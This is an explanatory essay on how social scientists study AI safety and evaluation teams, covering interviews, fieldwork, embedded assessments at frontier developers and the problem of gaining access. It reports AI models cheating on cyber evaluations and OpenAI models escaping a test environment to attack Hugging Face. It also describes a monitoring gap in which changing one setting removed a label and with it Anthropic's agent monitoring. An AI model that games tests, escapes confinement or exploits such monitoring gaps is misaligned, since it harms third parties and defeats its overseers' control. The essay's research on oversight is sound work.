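# Ethnographic fieldwork inside AI safety and evaluation teams

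## AI evaluation teams and the methods used to study them

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, employ teams to run these tests before release. Outside organisations, including government bodies, test many of the same models. The results influence whether a company releases a model, who may use it and under what restrictions.

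A small research literature studies the people who test AI systems. Most researchers in this field interview evaluators or read what they publish, while a few join a team and watch it work. In this last method, called ethnography, the researcher spends a sustained period in a group's daily life, keeps field notes, and writes an analysis from them. The argument for ethnography is that people make many decisions before anyone sees a score, and an outsider can rarely reconstruct them from the score.

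### From a risk to a release decision

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's testing, includes an evaluation of whether the model can run an influence campaign on its own. A variant without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive.

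Before a team can test for a risk such as influence campaigns, someone has to choose it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the British government's evaluation body was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes its rule of thumb for choosing. The institute concentrates on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, favours areas where government has special expertise, and avoids duplicating others' work. Staff then map how a capability could lead to harm and try to set thresholds, which are levels of capability that should trigger some protective action. The choice of risks is probably the hardest judgement for an outsider to question, because a risk that nobody selects gets no score.

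Next the team has to define what it is measuring. Nine national governments and the European Union have pooled advice on this in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers automated capability tests, mostly simpler than an agent running a campaign, but much of the sequence still applies. Evaluators should define the concept they want to measure before they run anything, and justify their tasks as a measure of it. The tasks usually don't match the concept exactly. Anthropic's evaluation, for example, uses simulated targets because it would be irresponsible to test a model's persuasion on members of the public without their knowledge. Further runs cannot show whether success against simulated people predicts success against real ones.

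The team then decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model performs at the level the team wants to measure. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, two to five test items for free exploration, 70 to 80% of items for tuning, and 20 to 30% that the team leaves unseen until the final run. Tuning on the final items inflates the score. If the team stops tuning too early, the score will be too low. The score also depends on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the team allows. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

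All of this work is done under time pressure. In its early account, the institute described three tiers of testing: automated checks that take a few days to run, a standard tier of one to two weeks that adds manual work, and an elevated tier of several weeks with full expert red teaming, in which specialists act as adversaries and try to make the system fail or cause harm. Testing moves to the next tier when the people reading the early results judge them "concerning or surprising."

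Scoring is nearly mechanical for some tests. In many cyber evaluations, the model must find a hidden string, called a flag, and a program checks whether it did. Open-ended tasks have no such answer, so evaluators write a rubric listing what a full or partial success must contain, and often have a second language model apply it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes a further option, in which people's subjective judgements or preferences serve as the standard. The International Network advises evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgements on a sample of outputs, so human graders remain the standard even where a machine does nearly all the marking.

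A captured flag also needs interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute caught all five models it examined taking shortcuts or prohibited actions in cyber tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Someone, perhaps helped by an automated scanner, has to decide whether a run broke the rules or found an unexpected but legitimate route, and then whether it counts.

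The International Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, and it was in interpreting its influence-campaign score that Anthropic called the score "inconclusive". Anthropic's reasons are that the test appears saturated, meaning that strong models score so high that it no longer separates them, and that its targets were simulated. Both reasons are fair, but the team knew about the simulated targets when it adopted the test, and a more cautious team could have treated a score in the threshold range as crossing the threshold until a better test showed otherwise. A fieldworker observing the team could have recorded who proposed the word "inconclusive", whether anyone objected, and whether the team had agreed beforehand on what would count as a crossing.

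Evaluators discount failures too. Mythos Preview could not complete a cyber range called Cooling Tower, which targets the systems that control industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections and had not really been tested on the industrial control systems.

A release decision draws on many readings of this kind. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, a threshold it labels CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for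 Fable 5. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. People chose "low" over "very low" through discussion, which an outsider cannot rerun as they could a benchmark if they had access to the model.

### Developers, third parties and governments

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. A developer's own team can test successive snapshots of a model during training, work with versions without safeguards, and see how colleagues already use the model. The team also works for the company that wants to release the product, but that does not by itself establish the team's motives. Burden and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want scientific understanding, from deployers, who care about commercial viability and safety in use, and from regulators,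 who want assurance. They count company employees who do research for scientific understanding as researchers. One team may well include both researchers and deployers, or one person may fill both roles in the same week.

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. METR researchers, for example, tested Mythos 5.1, and their findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research remained low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes wide differences in the scope, access and rigour of outside assessments. It finds that they concentrate on what models can do, with comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk or to their safety culture. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, and discusses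 assessments by outsiders who work inside the company.

Government institutes are also third parties, and the UK's AI Security Institute, whose cyber tests appear above, describes itself as one. Unlike a body such as METR, it can draw on national security expertise and answers to a government that wants to prepare for advances in AI. According to its early account, the institute divided its staff into groups with named lists and need-to-know access, and gave code names to each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise. Under such rules, even a researcher based inside the institute could miss most of a test.

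### What each method yields

Participant observation, the central technique of ethnography, means observing a group while taking part in its work. It mainly produces field notes, which record who was present, what they looked at, and what they said about a strange result before they knew what it meant. Fieldworkers usually also collect other material. Wu, who studied an AI lab inside a non-governmental organisation in 2023, gathered recordings, drawings, documents and code snippets, and kept notes on what happened separate from reflections on what it might mean.

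In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares a list of questions but departs from it as the conversation requires. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports on 22 such interviews with AI practitioners, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in which the researchers tailored, added or skipped questions to suit each person's experience. The recordings and transcripts contain people's accounts of their work, usually given some time after the event. Interviewers can reach many organisations with modest resources. Interviews can also bring out assumptions that people never voice while working, which the paper gives as a reason for using them. However, interviews don't let the researcher observe the meetings where decisions are made, and an evaluator may honestly remember a threshold as obvious when it took two weeks of argument to settle.

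Insider research is research on an organisation by someone who belongs to it, such as an intern or an employee. It can use either technique, and it also draws on what the researcher encounters on the job, such as internal messages, unfinished documents, and the experience of working to the same deadlines. Crooked Timber's essay *Observers Observed* (2023) discusses ethnographers who became technology workers and sometimes treat their own workplaces as field sites. Its author is one of them, having got a research job in the industry partly because of an ethnographic background.

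### Why sociologists watch laboratories

Sociologists had reason to distrust finished papers as a guide to scientific work long before anyone evaluated a language model. In the 1970s, Bruno Latour spent nearly two years in a biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, watching researchers turn messy traces from instruments into statements that other scientists would accept as facts. Such work became known as laboratory studies. Wu, who takes up the sociologist Florian Jaton's proposal to extend the approach to AI, justifies it by arguing that scientific reports tend to contain "purified accounts" of decisions and leave out the scaffolding that people used to reach them. A paper describes the method that worked but rarely mentions the ones that failed or why the researchers chose the one they did. This need not be dishonest, since a paper that included everything would be unreadable.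 Ranjit Singh's current fieldwork on scientists who use AI follows the same logic. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), Singh describes staying close to the places where scientific judgement happens, such as lab meetings, draft manuscripts and demonstrations of tools.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The evidence is thin, because one person coded only ten papers, and Navaie's interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. Still, if few outsiders check safety research after publication, it matters more how people checked it before.

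Observation also has limits. Aradau, Blanke and Pelizza, who convened a 2026 conference panel on methods for studying AI, point out that the design, testing and use of AI now spread across many places, which makes interviews, observation and document analysis harder to use. Latour could stand next to the instrument, but an evaluator's work may consist of one person reading transcripts on a laptop while a model runs in another company's data centre.

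### What researchers have studied so far

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the best-known study of AI safety as a culture, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined a community rather than a workplace. They asked how a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge forms and sustains itself. They analysed four sites: online forums and career advising (taken together), AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people drawn to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism and concern about existential risk had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", whose members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

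That study is now best read as history, because it describes a field that had just received a surge of money from the FTX Future Fund. The fund began committing large sums in 2022 and dissolved after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. The British institute started building its evaluation team only in November 2023, and the European and Illinois rules that mention third-party evaluation date from 2025 and 2026.

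Studying a community is different from studying a team. People write forum posts for an audience, and organisers design prize competitions to attract newcomers, so both are good evidence of what a community admires, which arguments it finds persuasive and how it recruits. A team works for an employer, towards a launch date, with a shared set of transcripts. Its members may never have read the forums, and even someone who has read them for years may spend the week repairing a broken grader. A researcher would need evidence from the discussion of a threshold to show that beliefs about extinction changed it.

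Fieldwork at events has the same drawback. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun describes an "anthropology of disruption" that involves going to the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI subcultures and holding off-the-record interviews. Sun mentions someone who thought AIs deserved the future more than humans do, but says this belief is probably not common within the AI labs. Going to a party can show a researcher that a view exists, but it is a poor way to find out how many evaluators hold it or whether it affects their work.

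Other researchers work from documents. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers and finds that authors in AI safety and AI ethics collaborate mostly within their own field. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, combines three studies, none of which is participant observation: an analysis of published safety experiments, a map of collaboration networks, and a reading of job advertisements. Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser presented an earlier version, based on 168 job postings, in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). They claim that AI safety is a "space between fields", a trading zone where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and resources. In their view, the field's ambiguities are useful to those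 in it rather than a sign of immaturity.

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students at Columbia, is apparently the network part of the same project and uses co-authorship data from 200 papers by 1,815 authors. People with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, a measure of how often someone sits on the shortest path between two others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three most prolific institutions but ranked well below elite universities for centrality, which the students read as insularity. Commenters objected that the students had picked the papers by hand from what insiders regard as the canon, and that fellowship programmes which borrow university mentors might exaggerate the universities' centrality. The objection is a good one, and the students accepted that a larger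 corpus would be a useful check. If the companies are insular, though, co-authorship is a weak way to study them, because most of their evaluators' work together produces no link to anyone outside.

Interview studies get closer to the work. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 red teamers, content moderators and product managers at various organisations about their daily work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists ten interviewees, half of them at for-profit companies and the rest at non-profits, universities and a civil society group. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), three of the 12 interviewees run evaluations at public agencies or lead a team that does. Its authors found participants through their own networks. The 22-interview red-teaming study uses "practitioners" broadly, to include doctoral students and an undergraduate, whose experience may have little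 in common with that of someone testing an unreleased model before a launch date.

Interviewers' own roles, backgrounds and interests affect what they can see and how they interpret it, which social scientists call positionality. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed researchers in AI safety and ethics, discloses that all its authors are academics in computer or information science and that three also engage with technical AI safety.

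As of December 2026, there appears to be no published full-length ethnography of a safety evaluation team at a frontier developer. The nearest match is *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), whose first author joined a small team building a chatbot. The panel that Aradau and colleagues convened included fieldwork in a Romanian computer science lab that works on the interpretability of image recognition, in another AI laboratory, and in a multinational financial company. The company let a doctoral researcher read its documents and interview key staff. The panel also included a two-year study of the Danish government's AI taskforce, a group of fourteen civil servants. The researchers on that study reported that they had "unsurprisingly" run into problems of access.

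## How researchers gain access

The researchers who ran into trouble with the Danish taskforce wanted to study fourteen civil servants. At a frontier developer, many more people can refuse a researcher access, and at different stages. The head of an evaluation team may welcome a researcher, only for the company's lawyers to delay the work for months. Even with a signed agreement, the researcher may find that the team argued about the important result in a chat channel the researcher can't open.

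There seems to be no full published account of a fieldworker negotiating access to a frontier developer's safety team. The closest documented cases are embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the terms the two sides have to settle. A fieldworker seeking access would probably meet most of the same obstacles and would have less to offer in return, since assessors find bugs for the developer.

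### From first contact to exit

First contact is usually an email or an introduction, and the person who receives it can refuse by not replying. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* identified 107 suitable people, invited 76 of them and conducted 22 interviews. The interviews required an hour at most, a good deal less than a request to sit with a team for three months.

An evaluator who replies to a researcher's request usually cannot give permission to observe the rest of the team. The researcher needs a gatekeeper, someone who can grant, limit or end access to the site, and preferably one who will argue for the visit internally. At a company, this might be a team lead or a research director. Executives can overrule the gatekeeper, and access may end if the gatekeeper changes jobs. The researcher's own institution can also block the study, which its ethics board normally has to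 approve in advance.

Researchers next deal with the company's lawyers and security staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists what they may ask of an assessor: background vetting, a company laptop, an escort, logged activity, a non-disclosure agreement, and limits on which notes leave the building. They are cautious because people on site overhear things, and because a court can order a company to hand over what an outsider wrote about it, as happened to Capital One with a consultant's report on a data breach. The lawyers can refuse access, and delay often ends a doctoral student's project too, because the funding runs out.

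If they approve, the two sides agree on a scope that sets which systems and people are included and for how long. The paper recommends that assessors get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that developers give reasons for denying any further request. Scope is harder to define for a fieldworker than for an assessor, who can ask for specific material such as monitoring logs. A fieldworker mostly wants to be present when something interesting happens, and nobody knows beforehand which meeting that will be.

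Once inside, the researcher faces smaller but more frequent refusals. Meeting organizers can leave the researcher off the invitation. Staff can speak more guardedly or move sensitive discussions to a channel the researcher can't see, and the paper lists both among the risks of an assessor's presence. Access to internal messaging is especially awkward because one channel may mix safety discussion with personal information and company strategy, which gives its owner a defensible reason to exclude the researcher entirely. At the British institute, which uses named lists and code names, even a colleague at the next desk might have to refuse the researcher's request for information.

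Researchers have to negotiate access again when they want to extend it. Outside evaluators who investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits after early drafts of their report exposed gaps. Anthropic's first embedded assessment ended with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Researchers who hope for a renewal have a motive to be agreeable, which may bias their notes well before anyone censors them.

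When the fieldwork ends, the company switches off the researcher's accounts and can enforce any agreement about which notes the researcher keeps and which the company deletes or holds in escrow. Employees may still withdraw their interviews if the consent terms allow it. Some agreements could also include clauses, discussed in the paper, that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings appear.

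### Studying people who can say no

Anthropologists were arguing about access to closed institutions long before AI companies existed. In *Up the Anthropologist* (1972), Laura Nader urged anthropologists, who had mostly studied the poor and the colonised, to "study up" as well by examining the institutions that hold power over other people's lives. She thought that a theory of society that left out the powerful would be a poor one, and that citizens needed to know how these institutions worked.

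Colleagues objected that researchers could not get access to the powerful, who did not want visitors, were busy, and were scattered across many places. Nader replied that anthropologists had faced access problems everywhere and treated solving them as part of the job, so it was odd to give up only when the people being studied were rich or influential. Nader also denied that participant observation was essential. Researchers who could not take part in a group's work might have to rely on interviews, memoirs and public documents instead.

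That reply is persuasive about whether to try, but it only briefly addresses a difference in power. A frontier developer has lawyers, badge readers and a legal right to keep people off its premises, and it does not need the researcher's goodwill.

Hugh Gusterson applied Nader's advice at a site that was harder to access than most. For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, without clearance to enter its classified areas. He lived in the town, got to know weapons scientists outside work, including through churches and social groups, and interviewed them about their careers. The book argues that nuclear tests served as rites of passage through which scientists became full members of the community. Gusterson could not observe the tests, so he based this argument largely on what scientists said about them.

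In *Studying Up Revisited* (1997), Gusterson named the approach "polymorphous engagement". It means meeting people in many scattered places and collecting whatever evidence is available, from formal interviews to newspapers and official documents, without giving participant observation priority over other methods.

The approach suited Gusterson's question because how people come to live with designing weapons also shows up outside work, in a church or over dinner. An evaluator may never mention outside work how their team settled on a particular threshold, and might be breaking a contract by doing so. A researcher who copies Gusterson's approach at a frontier developer can therefore expect to learn more about why people do this work than about how they reached a given decision.

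### Interviews and public events

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* studied red teaming through interviews, and its researchers did not seek access to teams. They chose interviews partly because companies do much of their red teaming confidentially and academic projects tend to stay confidential until publication. Interviews also let them reach people in eight countries. To discourage interviewees from idealising their past work, they based their questions on datasets and papers the interviewees had already released.

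The interviews showed how background affects people's understanding of red teaming. Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated it as a search through a vast space of possible prompts for as many successful attacks as possible. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. Nineteen worked only with single prompts rather than longer conversations, and many judged harm for a generic user without asking who in particular might be hurt. The researchers argue that these habits lead the field to overlook context, and the interviews support this claim reasonably well.

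However, the study's design limited the sample before anyone declined to take part. The researchers found candidates by searching public platforms for released datasets and papers, then ranked them by downloads, citations and similar measures. They left out work on security exploits and code generation. This search could not have found a person who tests unreleased models for a frontier developer and publishes nothing, or a dataset that a team abandoned after an argument. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students.

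Developers can refuse access to their models as well as to their offices. OpenAI cut off one interviewee's lab from its API after flagging the lab's red teaming as a breach of its terms. Such refusals shape what outside testers do, and therefore what an interviewer can ask them about.

Researchers can watch some red teaming at public events. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, combined 26 interviews with participant observation at three events. The fieldwork began in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where the researchers talked to people queuing for a red-teaming challenge, listened to experts on stage and joined hallway conversations. They later attended an expert test of election misinformation run by the AI Democracy Projects, and a community event in the Greenwood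 District of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

The report divides most red teaming of generative AI into four steps: organising a group of critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, inviting them to elicit bad behaviour, and analysing the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. An observer at a public event can see much of the first three, but the last often happens inside the company, where somebody decides which failures matter. Singh and colleagues themselves complain that such events restrict the public to testing systems that companies have already built, which also limits what a fieldworker can observe. Before participants arrive at DEF CON, the developer has already chosen the model, its safeguards and probably the kinds of failure it is willing to hear about.

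The interviews partly made up for this. Nine of the 26 interviewees worked in industry, and two more had experience in both industry and government. The *Red Teaming LLMs* study also tried to reach industry but interviewed only three people from it. Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. Singh and colleagues started from their own networks, asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling), and paid $25 per half-hour. They also masked affiliations, which may have made employees more willing to take part. As a result, readers can't tell whether an "industry practitioner focused on AI safety" works at a frontier developer or at a firm that buys its models.

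### Visits and jobs

In a negotiated visit, the host agrees to admit someone as a researcher. The published examples come from Wu's lab, the Danish taskforce and the financial company, which have less to hide than a frontier developer, or at least less to lose. Visitors owe the host little work and can ask naive questions, but they are easy to exclude because the team can work much the same without them.

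A researcher who takes a job or internship gets a login, a place in meetings and a reason to be in the room, without asking for each as a favour. The researcher has to be hired first, and the employer gains a say over their time and probably over publication. The research need not be about the employer. *Red Teaming LLMs* draws on interviews with people at many organisations other than IBM, although one of its two lead authors carried out the research during an internship at IBM Research.

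| Route | Who can refuse | What it opens | What it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated visit | Sponsor, executives, lawyers, security staff, each team member | Daily work, informal talk, changes of mind as they happen | Restricted projects and channels; long stays, if the host tires of the visitor |
| Job or internship | Hiring manager; later, whoever approves publications | Meetings, internal messages, the experience of deadlines | Sites that will not hire the researcher; time for notes; some freedom to publish |
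| Public events | Organisers; the developer that supplies the model | How outsiders probe a finished system, and what they count as a failure | Choices made before the event, and what the developer does with the results |
| Interviews alone | Each person invited, sometimes the employer | Many organisations, and people's reasons in their own words | Events as they unfold; work that interviewees may not discuss |
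| Embedded assessment | Senior management, lawyers, security staff | Live systems, internal records, staff and meetings within the agreed scope | Matters outside the scope; evidence that the developer redacts |

The routes combine well. A researcher might meet evaluators at a public event, interview several, and get an invitation to visit from one who found the conversation useful. The danger is that each step depends on having got along with someone in the previous one.

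### Embedded assessment

Of these routes, embedded assessment has so far given outsiders the deepest access to frontier developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for it on the grounds that many risks depend on how a developer uses its own models, specifically what its internal agents can access and whether anyone would notice them misbehaving. These agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing code or running experiments.

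The paper proposes that assessors examine at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls that confine them, and alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. Assessors would check how much activity the monitors cover, how often the monitors miss something harmful, and whether warnings reach a reviewer in time. They would test the security controls, for instance by telling a capable model to try to escape. They would study alignment throughout training as well as at the end, because worrying behaviour can appear partway through and leave no visible trace in the finished model. The paper suggests asking technical staff whether they expect current alignment methods to hold for the next three, six and twelve months, which a sociologist might also ask.

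METR carried out the first pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's agent monitoring. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The METR evaluator found that changing a single setting removed the label and with it the monitoring. Another bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent launches, unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day.

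The second pilot followed the incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site working through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They could not question the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, so they depended on the records that OpenAI's systems had happened to keep. They estimated that the transcripts lacked about 10% of what OpenAI's agents had done. They also had to hand much of the reading to other AI agents, which cost around $400,000 and were often unreliable.

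The paper recommends that assessors protect their independence by keeping full editorial control, disclosing conflicts of interest, and taking no payment that depends on the result. It also discusses rotating staff and making them wait before they join a developer they have assessed. It recommends publishing a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive material under narrow rules but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The assessors would say whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions.

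In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to hosting a team with "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

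METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had no veto, but it had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Without the redacted evidence, however, outsiders have to take a good part of the conclusions on trust. Anthropic's right to redact was also considerably broader than the narrow rules that the September paper recommends.

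Before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. On the last point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. I think good intentions cannot answer the objection about revocation, because assessors who can lose their access have a reason to avoid being difficult.

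An assessor and an ethnographer might want different things from the same meeting. The assessor wants to know whether the safeguards work and whether the company keeps its promises. With the label that switched off Anthropic's monitoring, for example, METR needed to show that the flaw existed and tell someone who could fix it. An ethnographer would ask how the team came to rely on the label, whether anyone had doubted it, and what else the team was working on that month. Staff are also likely to treat the two differently, since an assessor's report might reach the board.

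The methods of embedded evaluation and ethnographic fieldwork overlap a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees, which is about as much access as a fieldworker could want. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

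In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, as one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. A legal duty to host evaluators would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a developer could no longer remove them at will. Sociologists would still need an invitation from the developer. American law already imposes a similar requirement on slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a federal inspector present.

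### When a refusal counts as evidence

In *Algorithms as Culture* (2017), Nick Seaver, an anthropologist who studied the makers of music recommendation systems, argues that access is a continuing process. Researchers who get into an organisation meet further barriers inside it, many of which employees face too. On this view, partial access is itself data, because researchers can learn how the organisation works from who opens up, who refuses, and what people make a show of keeping secret.

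METR's redaction notice partly supports Seaver. It shows that Anthropic regards evidence about how far AI speeds up its research as valuable to competitors, and that the company would rather publish a conclusion without the supporting evidence than reveal that evidence. A fieldworker who recorded every such refusal, with the date, the person and the reason given, could compare them across teams and learn what each team guards most closely.

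Researchers can rarely uncover hidden decisions by looking at where they were refused access, because they usually can't tell why they were refused. A manager who keeps a visitor out of a meeting may be protecting a trade secret, a nervous colleague or an embarrassing result. Some refusals are also invisible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered the Anthropic pilot, left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell where something is missing. Studying refusals also would not have led METR to the setting that switched off Anthropic's monitoring, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

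Seaver's claim therefore holds only for some questions. Refusals are good evidence about secrecy and about who has the authority to refuse, but poor evidence about the substance of a decision. A researcher whom Anthropic turned away could write accurately about how the company handles outsiders, but would still not know who first called the influence-campaign result "inconclusive".

### Whom the gatekeepers let in

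The organisations that agree to a study may differ from those that decline. Suppose ten companies have evaluation teams, five careful and five careless, and four of the careful teams accept a fieldworker but only one of the careless teams does. The researcher visits these five sites, finds careful work at four, and reports that 80% of teams are careful when the true figure is 50%. The error comes from which teams agreed, so it would remain even if every observation were accurate and the researcher spent more time at the five sites.

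*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that when assessments are at the developer's discretion, developers may be more willing to commission one if they expect good results. It also points out that a voluntary system exposes participating companies to legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid. This selection bias can also run the other way. OpenAI let evaluators in after a very public failure, when refusing would also have hurt the company, so a collection of such cases would over-represent disasters.

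After a company agrees to take part, a gatekeeper still chooses which team to offer, and will probably pick one that is running well and has a manager who likes visitors. The gatekeeper also chooses the month. Staff who know when an assessor will arrive can tidy documents and rehearse, so the paper considers unannounced visits like those food and nuclear inspectors make. An ethnographer can hardly arrive unannounced, because the work depends on people's consent and some patience from them. A long stay partly makes up for this, since few teams can keep up a performance for months while also shipping a model.

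Gatekeepers also choose which researchers to admit. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in frontier models and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess. Both conditions are sensible, but people with that expertise tend to come from the same small professional community as the staff, which is the root of Gyges's complaint about social ties. Companies are likely to select ethnographers for sympathy. A company has little reason to admit someone who has already written that its safety work is for show, so critics end up writing from outside, with worse evidence.

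Interview studies also face refusals. *Red Teaming LLMs* reports inviting 76 people, 16 of whom worked in industry. Three of those 16 agreed (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%). The numbers are small, and two more acceptances from industry would have nearly closed the gap. The published figures let readers judge how much to rely on the three industry participants. Snowball sampling doesn't allow this check because it starts without a list of invitees against which to count refusals.

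A clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication would add another filter, and a worse one, because the developer would apply it after seeing the findings. The paper treats such clauses as a concession that may be needed to get developers to take part, and suggests that the public should still be told that the assessment took place. This disclosure matters because if a developer withdrew only when it disliked the findings, every published report would be favourable, and readers could detect the pattern only by knowing how many assessments went unpublished.

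## Working as an intern or employee while studying the team

A company that would turn away an ethnographer may still hire one for another job, such as engineer or summer intern, because the manager filling that job does not have to decide whether to let in a critic. But the job also brings assigned tasks, a supervisor and a personal interest in the team's success, all of which can affect what the ethnographer records.

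Researchers have worked for the laboratories they study since at least the 1970s. Two papers from 2026 describe the arrangement in unusual detail. One is by a governance officer at a startup preparing for the EU AI Act, and the other is by an engineer on a team that builds machine-learning tools for Brazil's federal government. Neither paper comes from a frontier developer.

### A technician, an ethnographer and a data scientist

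Latour worked in the laboratory he studied. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) reports that a senior member of the Salk Institute gave him an office, a part-time job as a technician, and free access to most discussions and to all the laboratory's papers. He stayed for 21 months. Two fellowships and a special grant from the institute paid for the fieldwork.

As a technician, Latour beheaded and skinned frogs, put pieces of the skin in beakers and measured how much a hormone darkened them. Colleagues looked over his shoulder and corrected the way he held his pipette. At the end of the day he drew a curve from the results and argued about it with his boss. For his own research he was also counting citations to the scientists' papers, and he noticed that the two tasks were much alike. In both, he took a small sample from a large mess, cleaned up the numbers and used the resulting curve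 to win an argument. He probably would not have reached this comparison through interviews alone, and it supports the book's claim that sociologists and biologists construct their accounts in essentially the same way.

Latour arrived knowing almost no science. His job gave him only modest technical skill and a small stake in the results, since his colleagues could redo any dilution he got wrong. Even so, he sometimes felt "completely assimilated" into the laboratory. Latour and Woolgar warn against "going native", which at its extreme means describing a group so entirely in its own terms that outsiders learn nothing. Jonas Salk, the institute's founder, wrote in his introduction to the book that Latour had come to "see sociology biologically". Salk found this interesting, but it might trouble a reader worried about Latour's independence.

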